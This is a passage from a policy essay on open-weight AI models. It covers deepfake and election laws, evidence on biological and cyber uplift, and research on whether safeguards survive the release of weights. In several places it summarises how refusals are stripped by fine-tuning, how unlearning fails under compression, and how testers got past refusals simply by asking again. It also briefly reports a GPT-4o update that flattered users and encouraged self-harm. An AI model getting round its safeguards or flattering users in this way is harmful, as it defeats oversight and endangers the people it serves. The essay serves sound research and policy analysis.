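Election laws mostly target the people who make or spread deceptive media. Since January 2024, South Korea has banned realistic deepfakes in election campaigning during the 90 days before a vote. Outside that period, campaigners may use them if they label them. Texas makes it a crime to create a deepfake video and have it published within 30 days of an election, if the aim is to injure a candidate or influence the result. A voter who passes on someone else's video does not commit this offence.

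The United States has no comparable national law. According to Steptoe's tracker, bills to ban deceptive AI media about federal candidates or to require labels on political advertisements had not moved past introduction as of August 2026.

A candidate who appears in a fake is easy to identify, but much of the harm falls on voters, who may never learn that they saw one. Timing also matters more than in most other cases, because a video posted the evening before an election can do its damage well before a 48-hour removal deadline.

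| Law | Who must comply | Main rule | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, crimes | Users | No publishing of non-consensual intimate images | 2 years in prison, or 3 if the victim is a minor |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, removal | Platforms | Remove reported images within 48 hours | Civil penalties through the FTC |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Developers and professional deployers | Mark output; label deepfakes and some text | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
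| China's labelling measures | AI services, platforms and users | Add, check and declare labels | Set by other Chinese laws |
| California AI Transparency Act | Large developers; platforms from 2027 | Embed hidden information; offer a detection tool | $5,000 per violation per day |
| EU nudification ban | Developers and professional deployers | No systems or uses that breach the ban | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
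| Minnesota's ban (on hold) | Developers, website operators and others | No nudification tools | $500,000 per violation |
| South Korea's election law | Campaigners | No realistic deepfakes for 90 days before a vote | 7 years in prison |
| Texas election law | People who create and publish deepfakes | No deceptive videos for 30 days before a vote | 1 year in jail |

### Harms that involve no media

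The main objection is that these rules do nothing about the dangers that worry supporters of release licences and mandatory tests. A model that helps someone break into a hospital's network or grow a virus produces code or instructions that the attacker uses in private, so there is no post for a platform to remove. Marking the code as AI-generated would not protect the hospital, and the victims may not learn of the attack until it has succeeded.

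Supporters could reply that the principle of targeting conduct still applies to hacking and making biological weapons, since both are crimes whatever tools the offender uses. But the principle works better for images, because much of the damage from a fake nude comes from its spread. Removing the image quickly can prevent some of the harm even after the crime, but nobody can withdraw a virus that is already infecting people.

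Existing laws and platform reporting systems fail to prevent some harms from synthetic media. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were deepfakes of colleagues. Fraud was already illegal, and the fakes appeared in a call rather than in a post that someone could have reported to a platform.

The argument for regulating content is therefore strong for public images of real people, but weak as a basis for general policy on foundation models. It shows that rules for capable models are incomplete, but it doesn't show that those rules are unnecessary.

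### Lawful speech and the cost to platforms

Another objection is that platforms will remove too much. The TAKE IT DOWN Act protects a platform from liability if it removes an image in good faith, even if the image is lawful, but a platform that wrongly leaves an image up risks a penalty. Because platforms have only 48 hours to decide, complying with a doubtful request is usually safest for them. The removal provisions contain no appeal for the person who posted the image and no specific penalty for a false request. Small platforms must meet the same deadline as large ones with fewer staff.

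The law could correct some of this without giving up quick removal. The 2026 version of the NO FAKES Act, a bill on unauthorised digital replicas of people, would penalise deceptive notices and let people whose posts are removed file a counter-notice. But counter-notices would add work for platforms and might expose victims to further contact with their abusers.

Victims' advocates often make the opposite complaint, that platforms and regulators act too slowly. In *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence*, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch asks for faster enforcement and substantial fines. It also wants the EU to examine whether victims should receive compensation when a platform leaves an image up too long.

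Bans on tools raise a different problem, because they apply before anyone has published anything. Masnick condemns nudification apps but argues that Minnesota's ban is far too broad. He contrasts it with an older Minnesota law on sharing private sexual images, which punishes only intentional sharing without consent and has exemptions for medicine, education and matters of public interest. Minnesota says it adopted the new ban to combat child sexual abuse material, but Masnick points out that the ban is not limited to images of minors and that such material was already illegal.

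The EU's narrower ban allows images made with consent, excludes cartoonish depictions and makes exceptions for some medical uses. These limits protect lawful speech, but they also make compliance harder, because an image generator cannot tell from a photograph whether the person in it has consented. Seck and Maier warn that checking consent could require people to identify themselves, which is particularly dangerous for sex workers. Providers may block lawful nudity altogether to avoid both the checks and the fines.

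EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that lawmakers rushed the bans through in a law meant to simplify the AI Act, when the Act already had a process for reviewing its list of prohibited practices.

### Marking and open weights

A hosted generator can add a watermark or metadata to every file before the user receives it. With an open-weight model, separate software often does the marking, and the user can leave it out. A duty on developers to mark output therefore has the same weakness as a duty to install filters.

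The EU's rule also does not directly bind someone who publishes only a model. Article 50 applies to providers of AI systems, so a company that builds an app on an open-weight model must mark the app's output, even if the app is open source. Tech Policy Press' *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice Explained* notes that providers of generative models can still sign the voluntary code. The first draft of that code suggested building the mark into the weights during training, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*. Users could not then avoid the mark by leaving out a piece of software, though further training might still weaken it.

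California addresses the problem by regulating licences and hosting sites. A provider that licenses its generator to others must require licensees to keep the marking, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled it. Revocation does not delete copies already downloaded, but from 2027, websites that offer model weights for download may not knowingly offer a generator that does not add the required information. This could make unmarked models harder to find, though it would give hosting sites another set of rules to check.

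Supporters can fairly reply that marking is useful even if some people avoid it, because many users of hosted services have no reason to remove a mark. Marks do less against a determined abuser, who has a strong motive to remove them. The relevant rules in that case are the criminal offence and the platform's duty to remove the image, which apply whether or not the image is marked.

### Content rules alongside model rules

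Content rules and controls on models can work together. Seck and Maier describe the EU's nudification ban as a complement to its platform law. Platforms deal with images that people have posted, while the ban covers the tools that make them. The AI Act's separate duties for models with systemic risk address dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The US Congress has so far enacted content rules but not mandatory model tests, so it has given much stronger protection to people depicted in fake nudes than to hospitals facing AI-assisted attacks.

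The EU ban also shows that a rule about harmful content can become a rule about model design. To comply, a developer may have to clean its training data and train the model to refuse requests for the banned content, whatever the model's size. The regulation is looser for open releases in one respect, because when people get around the safeguards, the developer's response has to be reasonable given how it distributed the system.

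How far the ban restricts open image generators will depend on what counts as a "significant technical modification". Switching off a filter like Stable Diffusion's hardly seems significant, so a removable filter would probably not be an adequate safeguard by itself. Fine-tuning a model on thousands of explicit images might well count as significant. If regulators decided it did not, developers might have to stop publishing capable image models, and the ban would amount to a restriction on weights.

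## How much risk released weights add

The dispute over open weights depends partly on a model's marginal risk, which is the harm that publishing it makes possible beyond what people could already do. Researchers have studied this mainly for biological weapons, hacking and abusive images. The evidence of added harm is strongest for images and has grown quickly for hacking. Most of the evidence on biological weapons comes from models that are now out of date.

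### A framework for marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, adapted a method that security engineers use to study threats. Most of the 25 authors were academics, but some worked for Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub, which publish or host open models. The framework has six steps. One of the paper's own examples is an attacker who uses a model to search software for flaws:

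| Step | Question | Answer in early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would do what, and with what resources? | Anyone from a lone hacker to a state looks for flaws to exploit |
| 2. Existing risk | How much of this happens without open models? | Attackers already have free tools, such as "fuzzers", which feed a program unusual input until it crashes |
| 3. Existing defences | What already limits the damage? | Companies run the same tools first, pay outsiders to report flaws and use several layers of protection |
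| 4. Marginal risk | What do open models add? | No known case of an attacker succeeding this way |
| 5. Ease of defence | Can defenders adapt to the added risk? | Yes, because the same models help them find and fix flaws |
| 6. Assumptions | What has to remain true? | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them |

Steps 2 and 3 set the baseline, so step 4 counts only the risk that open models add. Kapoor and colleagues also compared open models with hosted ones. The provider of a hosted model can monitor its users, but security teams also search for software flaws as part of their normal work, so the provider may not be able to tell which users are attackers. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low.

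By late 2026 the answer to step 4 looked different. When Firefox's developers fix a flaw in the browser, the corrected code can become public before users receive the update. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, worked backwards from such fixes to the original flaws and built working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks would have needed only one click from a victim. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, add that the model worked autonomously and that the browser has more than 200 million users. This was a controlled test, so it does not show that criminals have done the same, but it weakens the assumption in step 6, at least until software makers deliver fixes faster.

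Kapoor and colleagues also used the framework to check seven earlier studies of misuse, and found that six were incomplete. They concluded only that those studies had not demonstrated an added risk, not that open models were safe. The framework is not enough on its own to decide whether to release a model, because it leaves out the benefits of release and any threat that nobody has thought of yet.

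### Novices in the laboratory

For biology, the most direct evidence comes from uplift trials, which compare people who have AI with people who have only the internet. The early trials tested planning, not laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews two of them. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 participants and found at most a mild gain, which was not statistically significant. The research institute RAND found no significant difference between attack plans people wrote with and without a language model. Both trials used models from 2023, so they reveal little about current ones.

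By early 2025 models did much better on written tests. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. It was unclear whether a beginner could turn such answers into working experiments.

In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site tested this by randomly dividing 153 people with little or no laboratory experience into two groups (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used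 a harmless stand-in virus, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

Access to AI did not help participants complete the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI (5.2%) completed them, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants with AI also tended to get further through each procedure before failing. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

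The trial was too small to show that AI had no effect, although it is often described as showing this. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its results still make a very large effect from mid-2025 models unlikely. The tasks were easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

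*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) changed how the result should be read by reanalysing the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. One core task required people to choose the right pieces of DNA and then join them. Active Site had recorded 56 people in the AI group requesting the right pieces and only 12 of them completing the task, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate for the hands-on part could be as high as 41%, not 21%.

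Much of the failure therefore came from choices that a better model could have corrected, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. The 41% may still be too high for the whole group, because the people who chose correctly may also have been the most careful in the laboratory. Nobody has yet published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models.

AI helps beginners much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 57 novices attempted written questions, coding and other digital tasks from eight biology benchmarks. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. This result is consistent with Active Site's because answering a question about an experiment is different from carrying it out.

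Biosecurity researchers disagree about how much protection that difference gives. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. They base this on their team's roughly 60 years of combined laboratory experience, not on a trial. Chan and colleagues still consider hands-on work a substantial barrier, and note that no published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen that worked in the laboratory. They also think people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than beginners, because they can ask better questions and recognise bad answers. Trials of novices could miss this group.

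Even a large uplift would not translate directly into attacks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters said they would expect the chance of a human-caused outbreak to double if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. This is only an opinion, but it gives policymakers an idea of how large an effect would matter.

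### OpenAI's worst-case test

These trials measure how much AI adds to what people can do with the internet, but not how much publishing a model's weights adds to the AI they already have. OpenAI tried to estimate the effect of a release before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI played a well-resourced attacker. They used reinforcement learning to make one version of the model, which had access to a web browser, as good as possible at biological tasks, and they trained another on hacking puzzles. They then compared both versions with existing open and closed models.

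Both versions did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its high-risk threshold. But on a test of laboratory troubleshooting and practical know-how, gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model (Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot scored about the same. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological abilities available in open models but would not substantially advance them.

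OpenAI wanted to release gpt-oss and was evaluating its own work, but its method was more demanding than testing the finished model unmodified. The result applies only to gpt-oss and to the models available in mid-2025.

The comparison with closed models also leaves out their safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. An open model with the same score lacks whatever protection those safeguards provide. However, many specialised biology tools are already open. Chan and colleagues cite an assessment of 57 leading tools, in which 61.5% of those classified as potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

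### How far open models trail in hacking

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the two kinds of test behind its July estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag. The first consists of 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier.

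For the other kind of test, AISI built "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model must break into without help. One involves a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. They also have no defenders, so a good result does not mean a model could break into a well-protected company.

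The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. Open models were also cheaper to use. A long run on a range cost about $85 with either Claude model and $46 with GLM-5.2. Safeguards barely hindered AISI, which got past occasional refusals by DeepSeek's V4-Pro by asking again.

In July it was unclear whether open models could match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in the spring. They have since come close. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi, whose weights became public in November, matched Anthropic's June model on three new cyber ranges with stronger security. AISI considers the gap between open and closed models broadly unchanged, but anyone can now download a model that is better at hacking than earlier open models.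 Closed models have also improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two models, with their safeguards switched off, broke into its hardest range in every completed run.

### Why estimates of the lag differ

To measure the lag, researchers take an open model's score on a test and find out when a closed model first reached it. The lag is the time between the two releases:

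| Source | Open model | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Index of hacking tests | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | General ability | 177 days |

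The Epoch AI figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and the last two figures come from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

How far open models seem to lag behind closed ones depends most on the choice of test. Open models tend to do better on short tasks than on long ones, where a model has to keep to a plan for hours. They can also do badly at one particular skill, such as turning known software flaws into complete attacks. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 on that skill. The Decoder reports that K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, although it beat GLM-5.2. Developers can also tune a model to do well on popular public tests, which would make the lag look shorter than it is.

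The measured lag between closed and open models also depends on which release dates are compared. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service in October, about four months after Anthropic's June model, and published its weights a month later. The five-month lag to the release of the weights is the better measure of risk from open weights, because Moonshot could still monitor users until then. The lag can also be counted from before the closed model's public release, since companies first use their best models internally or give them to selected partners.

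The same lag in months can mean a larger or smaller difference in ability, depending on how fast models improve. If closed models start improving faster, an open model that stays five months behind will be further behind in ability, and each new open release will also be a bigger improvement for anyone who wants to misuse it.

### Attacks with open models

Evidence from real attacks is less precise than these tests. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind. The agency thought good security practice would have prevented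 nearly all the attacks it had seen.

This is good evidence that attackers use open models, but it does not show how many attacks would have failed without them. Some attackers evidently used resold access instead. Providers can close resold accounts once they notice them, so attackers who lost open models would probably have had more trouble, at least for a while.

*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) reconsidered the cyber risks of open models after companies disclosed a wave of critical software flaws in October. Lambert, who advocates for open models, thought the cyber risks of AI had started to materialise, but also that the disclosures probably reflected more people working to find and repair flaws. A flaw can be disclosed without having been exploited, and its disclosure may mean that defenders found it before attackers did.

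### Image models of real people

For abusive images, researchers can see more of the misuse itself. People made such images before open models existed, first with Photoshop and later with simpler AI tools. Kapoor and colleagues mention a Telegram bot that had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women by 2020. Open models added the ability to fine-tune an image generator on one person. Once someone shares the resulting variant, people with no technical skill can make new pictures of the victim, often on an ordinary laptop. Kapoor and colleagues therefore found considerable marginal risk.

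*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) used model descriptions on Hugging Face and Civitai, a site for sharing image models, to identify almost 35,000 model variants made to depict identifiable people. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since November 2022. About 96% depicted women, from celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Making a variant could take as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

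These figures count models and downloads, not images or victims. Some variants may have had harmless uses, although many of the descriptions indicated a sexual purpose. The study also could not count privately shared variants, so the true number is probably higher. Bengio and colleagues say there is still limited systematic data on how common and severe such abuse is.

Hosted models can cause the same harm if the provider allows it, as xAI did with Grok. Open image models therefore add a lot of risk compared with a hosted service that blocks such requests, but much less compared with one that does not. Withholding new image models would also do little about the ones people already have. Kapoor and colleagues thought it was no longer feasible to stop general image models from spreading, but that websites could still remove variants made for abuse.

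### Compared with what?

The size of a marginal risk depends on the baseline. Suppose a threat causes an expected harm of 100 a year without AI, and 130 with the open models that already exist. A developer then releases the weights of a new model, and the harm rises to 136. If the developer had only hosted the model, the harm would have risen to 132. The marginal risk of the release is 36 compared with a world without AI, 6 compared with existing open models, and 4 compared with hosting.

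Developers usually compare a new model with existing ones, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This makes sense for judging one company's decision, because keeping one more model private would not remove the others. Hedlin makes a similar argument about countries. If American developers stopped publishing weights, he expects that Chinese models would keep spreading and the United States would have less influence over their safety.

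But if every developer reasons this way, small increases in risk can add up. If each release raises expected harm by 5% over the last, a regulator that accepts any increase of 5% or less will approve them all, and after 15 releases the harm will have more than doubled (1.05^15 ≈ 2.1). A careless developer that releases an untested model can also make later releases look safer, because that model becomes part of the baseline as soon as people can download it.

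Measuring against a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023, would show the total increase in risk, but it would attribute to a new model risks that earlier models had already created. The baseline would also need adjusting as defences improved. Zhang notes that researchers often struggle to agree on a baseline.

Lawmakers have already chosen different baselines. The EU's Code of Practice compares a model with the best one already public, so the baseline rises as better models are released. The FRONTIER Act leaves other foundation models out of the comparison, so improvements in those models would not change its baseline. A regulator could ask developers for both a comparison with the latest models, to judge a single release, and a comparison with a fixed date, to decide whether the rules for all releases need to change.

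## Whether safeguards can survive the release of weights

The case for restricting weights depends on published models keeping dangerous abilities that people can unlock. If developers could durably leave those abilities out, they could publish the rest of the model, and a release licence would prevent much less harm. Researchers have made progress on removing biological knowledge, though only in small models, and much less progress on hacking abilities.

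Training a model to refuse harmful requests is not enough to prevent misuse once its weights are released, because the harmful knowledge stays in them. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, most with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Tampering could make each model comply with harmful requests while preserving at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test. Smaller trials on models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters gave similar results. Training on harmless data also weakened refusals, so a company that adapts a model for customer service may accidentally damage the model's safeguards. People who want a model without refusals rarely have to make one, since Hugging Face already hosts thousands, according to Özcan and colleagues.

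### Filtering the training data

Developers can instead remove dangerous material before training, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They searched every document for terms associated with biological threats. The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two of the terms, about 8% of the collection. In a second version, a small AI classifier checked some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

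The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on questions about biology relevant to weapons, and about as well on other subjects. When the team tried to teach them the missing material, they resisted up to 10,000 training steps (adjustments of the weights) on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what models protected by leading methods applied after training could withstand. Training on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either.

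O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many. Anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) adds that such an attack may cost only tens of dollars. Good training data may be harder to get. Making the experiment's fairly harmless dataset and its tests cost more than $200,000, and a dangerous dataset would probably require rarer expertise. Nobody has measured how much protection this difficulty gives.

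Two teams refined the method in 2026, using medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, so a news article with one medical sentence stayed usable. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The token-filtered model also learned to refuse medical questions more reliably than the unfiltered one, which eases a common worry that a model must understand dangerous material to refuse requests for it.

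Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined document filtering with active suppression. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, they added one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had removed. They then counted how much medical text it took to bring models with about a billion parameters up to the level of an unfiltered one:

| Method | Tokens needed | Compared with document filtering |
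|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 100,000 | 1× |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 150,000 | 1.5× |
| Token filtering | 230,000 | 2.2× |
| Document filtering with suppression | 2.09 million | 20× |

Suppression did little harm to general ability, and its advantage grew with the size of the model. But two million tokens is only about 15 books' worth of text. When Glarou and Jaggi kept training beyond that point, the suppressed model ended up answering medical questions about as well as the token-filtered one.

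These results also depend heavily on the test. Document filtering failed after about 100,000 tokens in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment but withstood 300 million in O'Brien's. Glarou and Jaggi counted tokens until a model could predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered one, and part of that improvement may come from learning how such articles are written. O'Brien's team instead asked questions on a narrower subject. A regulator that required filtered models to withstand a certain number of tokens would therefore also have to specify the test.

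### What filtering leaves in

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues included a scientific abstract containing the answer to a question in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing of a topic, prevented this. But no defence they tried, alone or combined with filtering, withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied text.

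O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the text can also read it without the model. This argument is good for simple questions but weaker for a novice who cannot tell which papers matter or how to combine them. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of how much worse a large model is at using such documents when it lacks background knowledge of the subject.

Filtering training data works best for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. It has not reliably prevented toxic language or a willingness to help with crimes, which do not depend on specialised knowledge. Hacking skills are difficult to filter out because attackers and defenders need much the same ones, and a model that had never seen a software flaw would probably write worse code. This gap is serious because the evidence of added risk from open models has grown fastest for hacking. Filtering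 also cannot stop someone from fine-tuning an image generator on a victim's photographs, although a generator trained without sexual images would probably be less useful for abuse.

Even in biology, the success of filtering depends on how developers do it. Casper and colleagues report that one version was ineffective when OpenAI applied it to gpt-oss. The successful experiments also used small models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is almost 60 times larger than O'Brien's models, and researchers do not yet know how often large models can infer a missing fact from harmless ones.

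### Changing a model after training

Most developers of open models would prefer a safeguard they could add to a finished model, because training a new one is expensive. Researchers have tried two related methods. Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. Tamper-resistant training is meant to make safeguards hard to remove, often by simulating attacks during training.

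Early results overstated how well these defences worked. Developers often reported that their defences withstood thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When other researchers attacked the same kinds of defence, the best held for only several hundred training steps, according to Casper and colleagues. The original tests had often used a narrow set of attacks, and a defence can work against the attack its designers expected but fail against a slightly different one.

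In 2026, Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood full-strength attacks while preserving the model's abilities. They also tested models that other teams had hardened. One was somewhat harder to misuse, but it scored only 18% on a general knowledge test, compared with about 45% for the unprotected model. Some defences did much better against weaker attacks once the team had tuned them. These defences may be useful against accidental damage or unskilled attackers, but they cannot justify releasing a dangerous model.

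Unlearning has a similar weakness. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of the field, describes research in which existing methods mostly hid knowledge instead of removing it, and a very small amount of further training restored most of it. Knowledge can also return when nobody is trying to recover it. People often compress a model by storing each weight less precisely, so that it fits on a smaller computer. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) found that existing unlearning methods failed under one common level of compression. It proposes a method that does better on multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and cyber hazards, but does not present it as a complete solution. A safety certificate based only on the uncompressed model could therefore be wrong about the version people run.

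A newer idea is to train the model so that certain abilities sit in separate modules, which the developer can withhold when it publishes the rest. Vetted biologists might then use the complete model through a hosted service while everyone else downloads the reduced one. Tse and colleagues note that researchers have so far demonstrated this only at small scale.

### How hosted models compare

Safeguards on hosted models sometimes fail too. Users find prompts that get past both trained refusals and the provider's filters, and Rathi and Radford consider such prompts easy to find. Attackers can also misuse fine-tuning services, and competitors can distil a model's abilities. It would be misleading to compare an open model whose safeguards someone has removed with a hosted model whose safeguards always work.

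The main difference between hosted and open-weight models is that a developer can withdraw a hosted model after a failure. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss, which people were downloading more than three million times a month by the time Casper and colleagues wrote about it. The provider of a hosted model can also monitor users and close accounts.

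This advantage depends on how quickly the provider acts. Suppose users find ten ways around a hosted model's safeguards in a year, at different times, and the provider closes each one after two weeks. The model is exposed for 20 weeks. If someone removes an open model's safeguards in the first week and shares the result, people can use that version for the other 51 weeks and for years afterwards. A hosted provider that took five weeks to fix each problem would have almost no advantage in exposure, though it could still identify some of the people responsible.

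Filtering can also help hosted models. A prompt cannot extract a fact the model never learned, and anyone who steals the weights gets a less dangerous model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could keep sensitive documents in a separate library and let the model consult it only when serving trusted users.

Some researchers are looking for arrangements between hosting and open release. The developer could keep part of the model on its own servers and let the rest run on the user's machine, but attackers can easily reconstruct the missing part if it is small. The developer could also publish the model in encrypted form, but current methods can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, far too few for a frontier model. Casper and colleagues think these methods could at best be useful as steps before a full release or in a few special cases.

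### Testing for the worst case

A release standard could require every developer to attack its own safeguards before publishing a model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and judge the model by what it can do after the attack. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documents for ten of the most-downloaded open model families of 2025 and found such a test reported only for gpt-oss. The documents for six families mentioned selecting training data for safety, and none mentioned tamper-resistant training. Some developers may have done more than they reported, and the review covers models released up to October 2025.

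The November 2026 framework by Tse and colleagues requires worst-case testing of frontier open-weight models. Auditors would need full access to the weights, and testers would try many kinds of changes, including fine-tuning the model, compressing it and merging it with others. Developers would repeat the relevant tests after a material change to the model, its tools or the release plan.

Safeguards on released weights would have to withstand skilled attackers, even if most users are not skilled. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and organisations with resources like those of the original developer. The strongest groups can remove safeguards and publish the altered model for ordinary users to download, so safeguards that stop 999 people out of 1,000 may protect nobody if the remaining person shares an altered copy.

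The framework then sorts models into three zones:

| Zone | Risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Acceptable even if others modify the model | Publishes the weights, with documentation and a way to report problems |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with further measures | Starts with hosted, gated or staged access |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspends the release and reassesses the model |

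Z.AI, which helped write the framework, released GLM-5.3 in stages. It first let selected security partners evaluate the model, then opened hosted access more widely, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. In a later controlled test, the model turned Firefox's software fixes into working attacks. The staged release gave defenders some time but did not remove this ability from the weights.

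The framework is voluntary and leaves much to developers' judgement. They would weigh a model's abilities, likely attackers and conditions of use against society's ability to cope with the harm, with no set threshold for each. This lets them take account of better defences, but a company that wants to release its model could also judge it generously. Casper and colleagues add that researchers have no standard procedure for tampering tests, which gives developers a reason to choose safeguards that do well on easy tests.

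A binding standard would therefore need to state how much computing power, time and data the testers may use, and whether the model can search for information. Passing should mean that a well-equipped team failed to recover a dangerous ability. That is useful evidence, but no test can rule out a better attack later. Government laboratories may have to run the most sensitive tests, since the material needed to attack a biology safeguard properly could be dangerous.

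### Requiring filtered data

Governments could also require developers to filter dangerous material out of training data. O'Brien's results suggest that this takes little additional computation. Some developers already filter their data for other reasons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing sexual content and personal data, but leaves filters for individual harms to future work.

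The greater harm may be to legitimate science. O'Brien's filters removed many harmless documents, and in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, suppressing medical knowledge damaged the models' knowledge of biology more than their general knowledge, so a vaccine researcher might get a worse model. Developers may also not discover that a filter is bad until the end of a long training run, when correcting it could mean starting again.

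Compliance would be hard to check. A developer could in principle prove cryptographically what data it had used, but Casper and colleagues consider this too expensive for large models at present. Regulators could instead require a result, such as that testers with a stated budget cannot restore a certain kind of knowledge, and let developers choose between filtering, suppression and a better method. Regulators would then also avoid publishing a detailed list of what to remove.

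A filtering rule would do little at first, because people could keep using older, unfiltered models. It would matter more as those models fell behind newer ones, provided that leading developers in other countries also filtered.

Companies also have limited reason to pay for better safeguards, since much of the benefit goes to other people. Özcan and colleagues want more targeted investment in research on safeguards. Governments could fund it and require developers to let independent researchers test their safeguards without legal threats. Some large open-weight developers still do not consistently allow such testing.

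### Release documents and derived models

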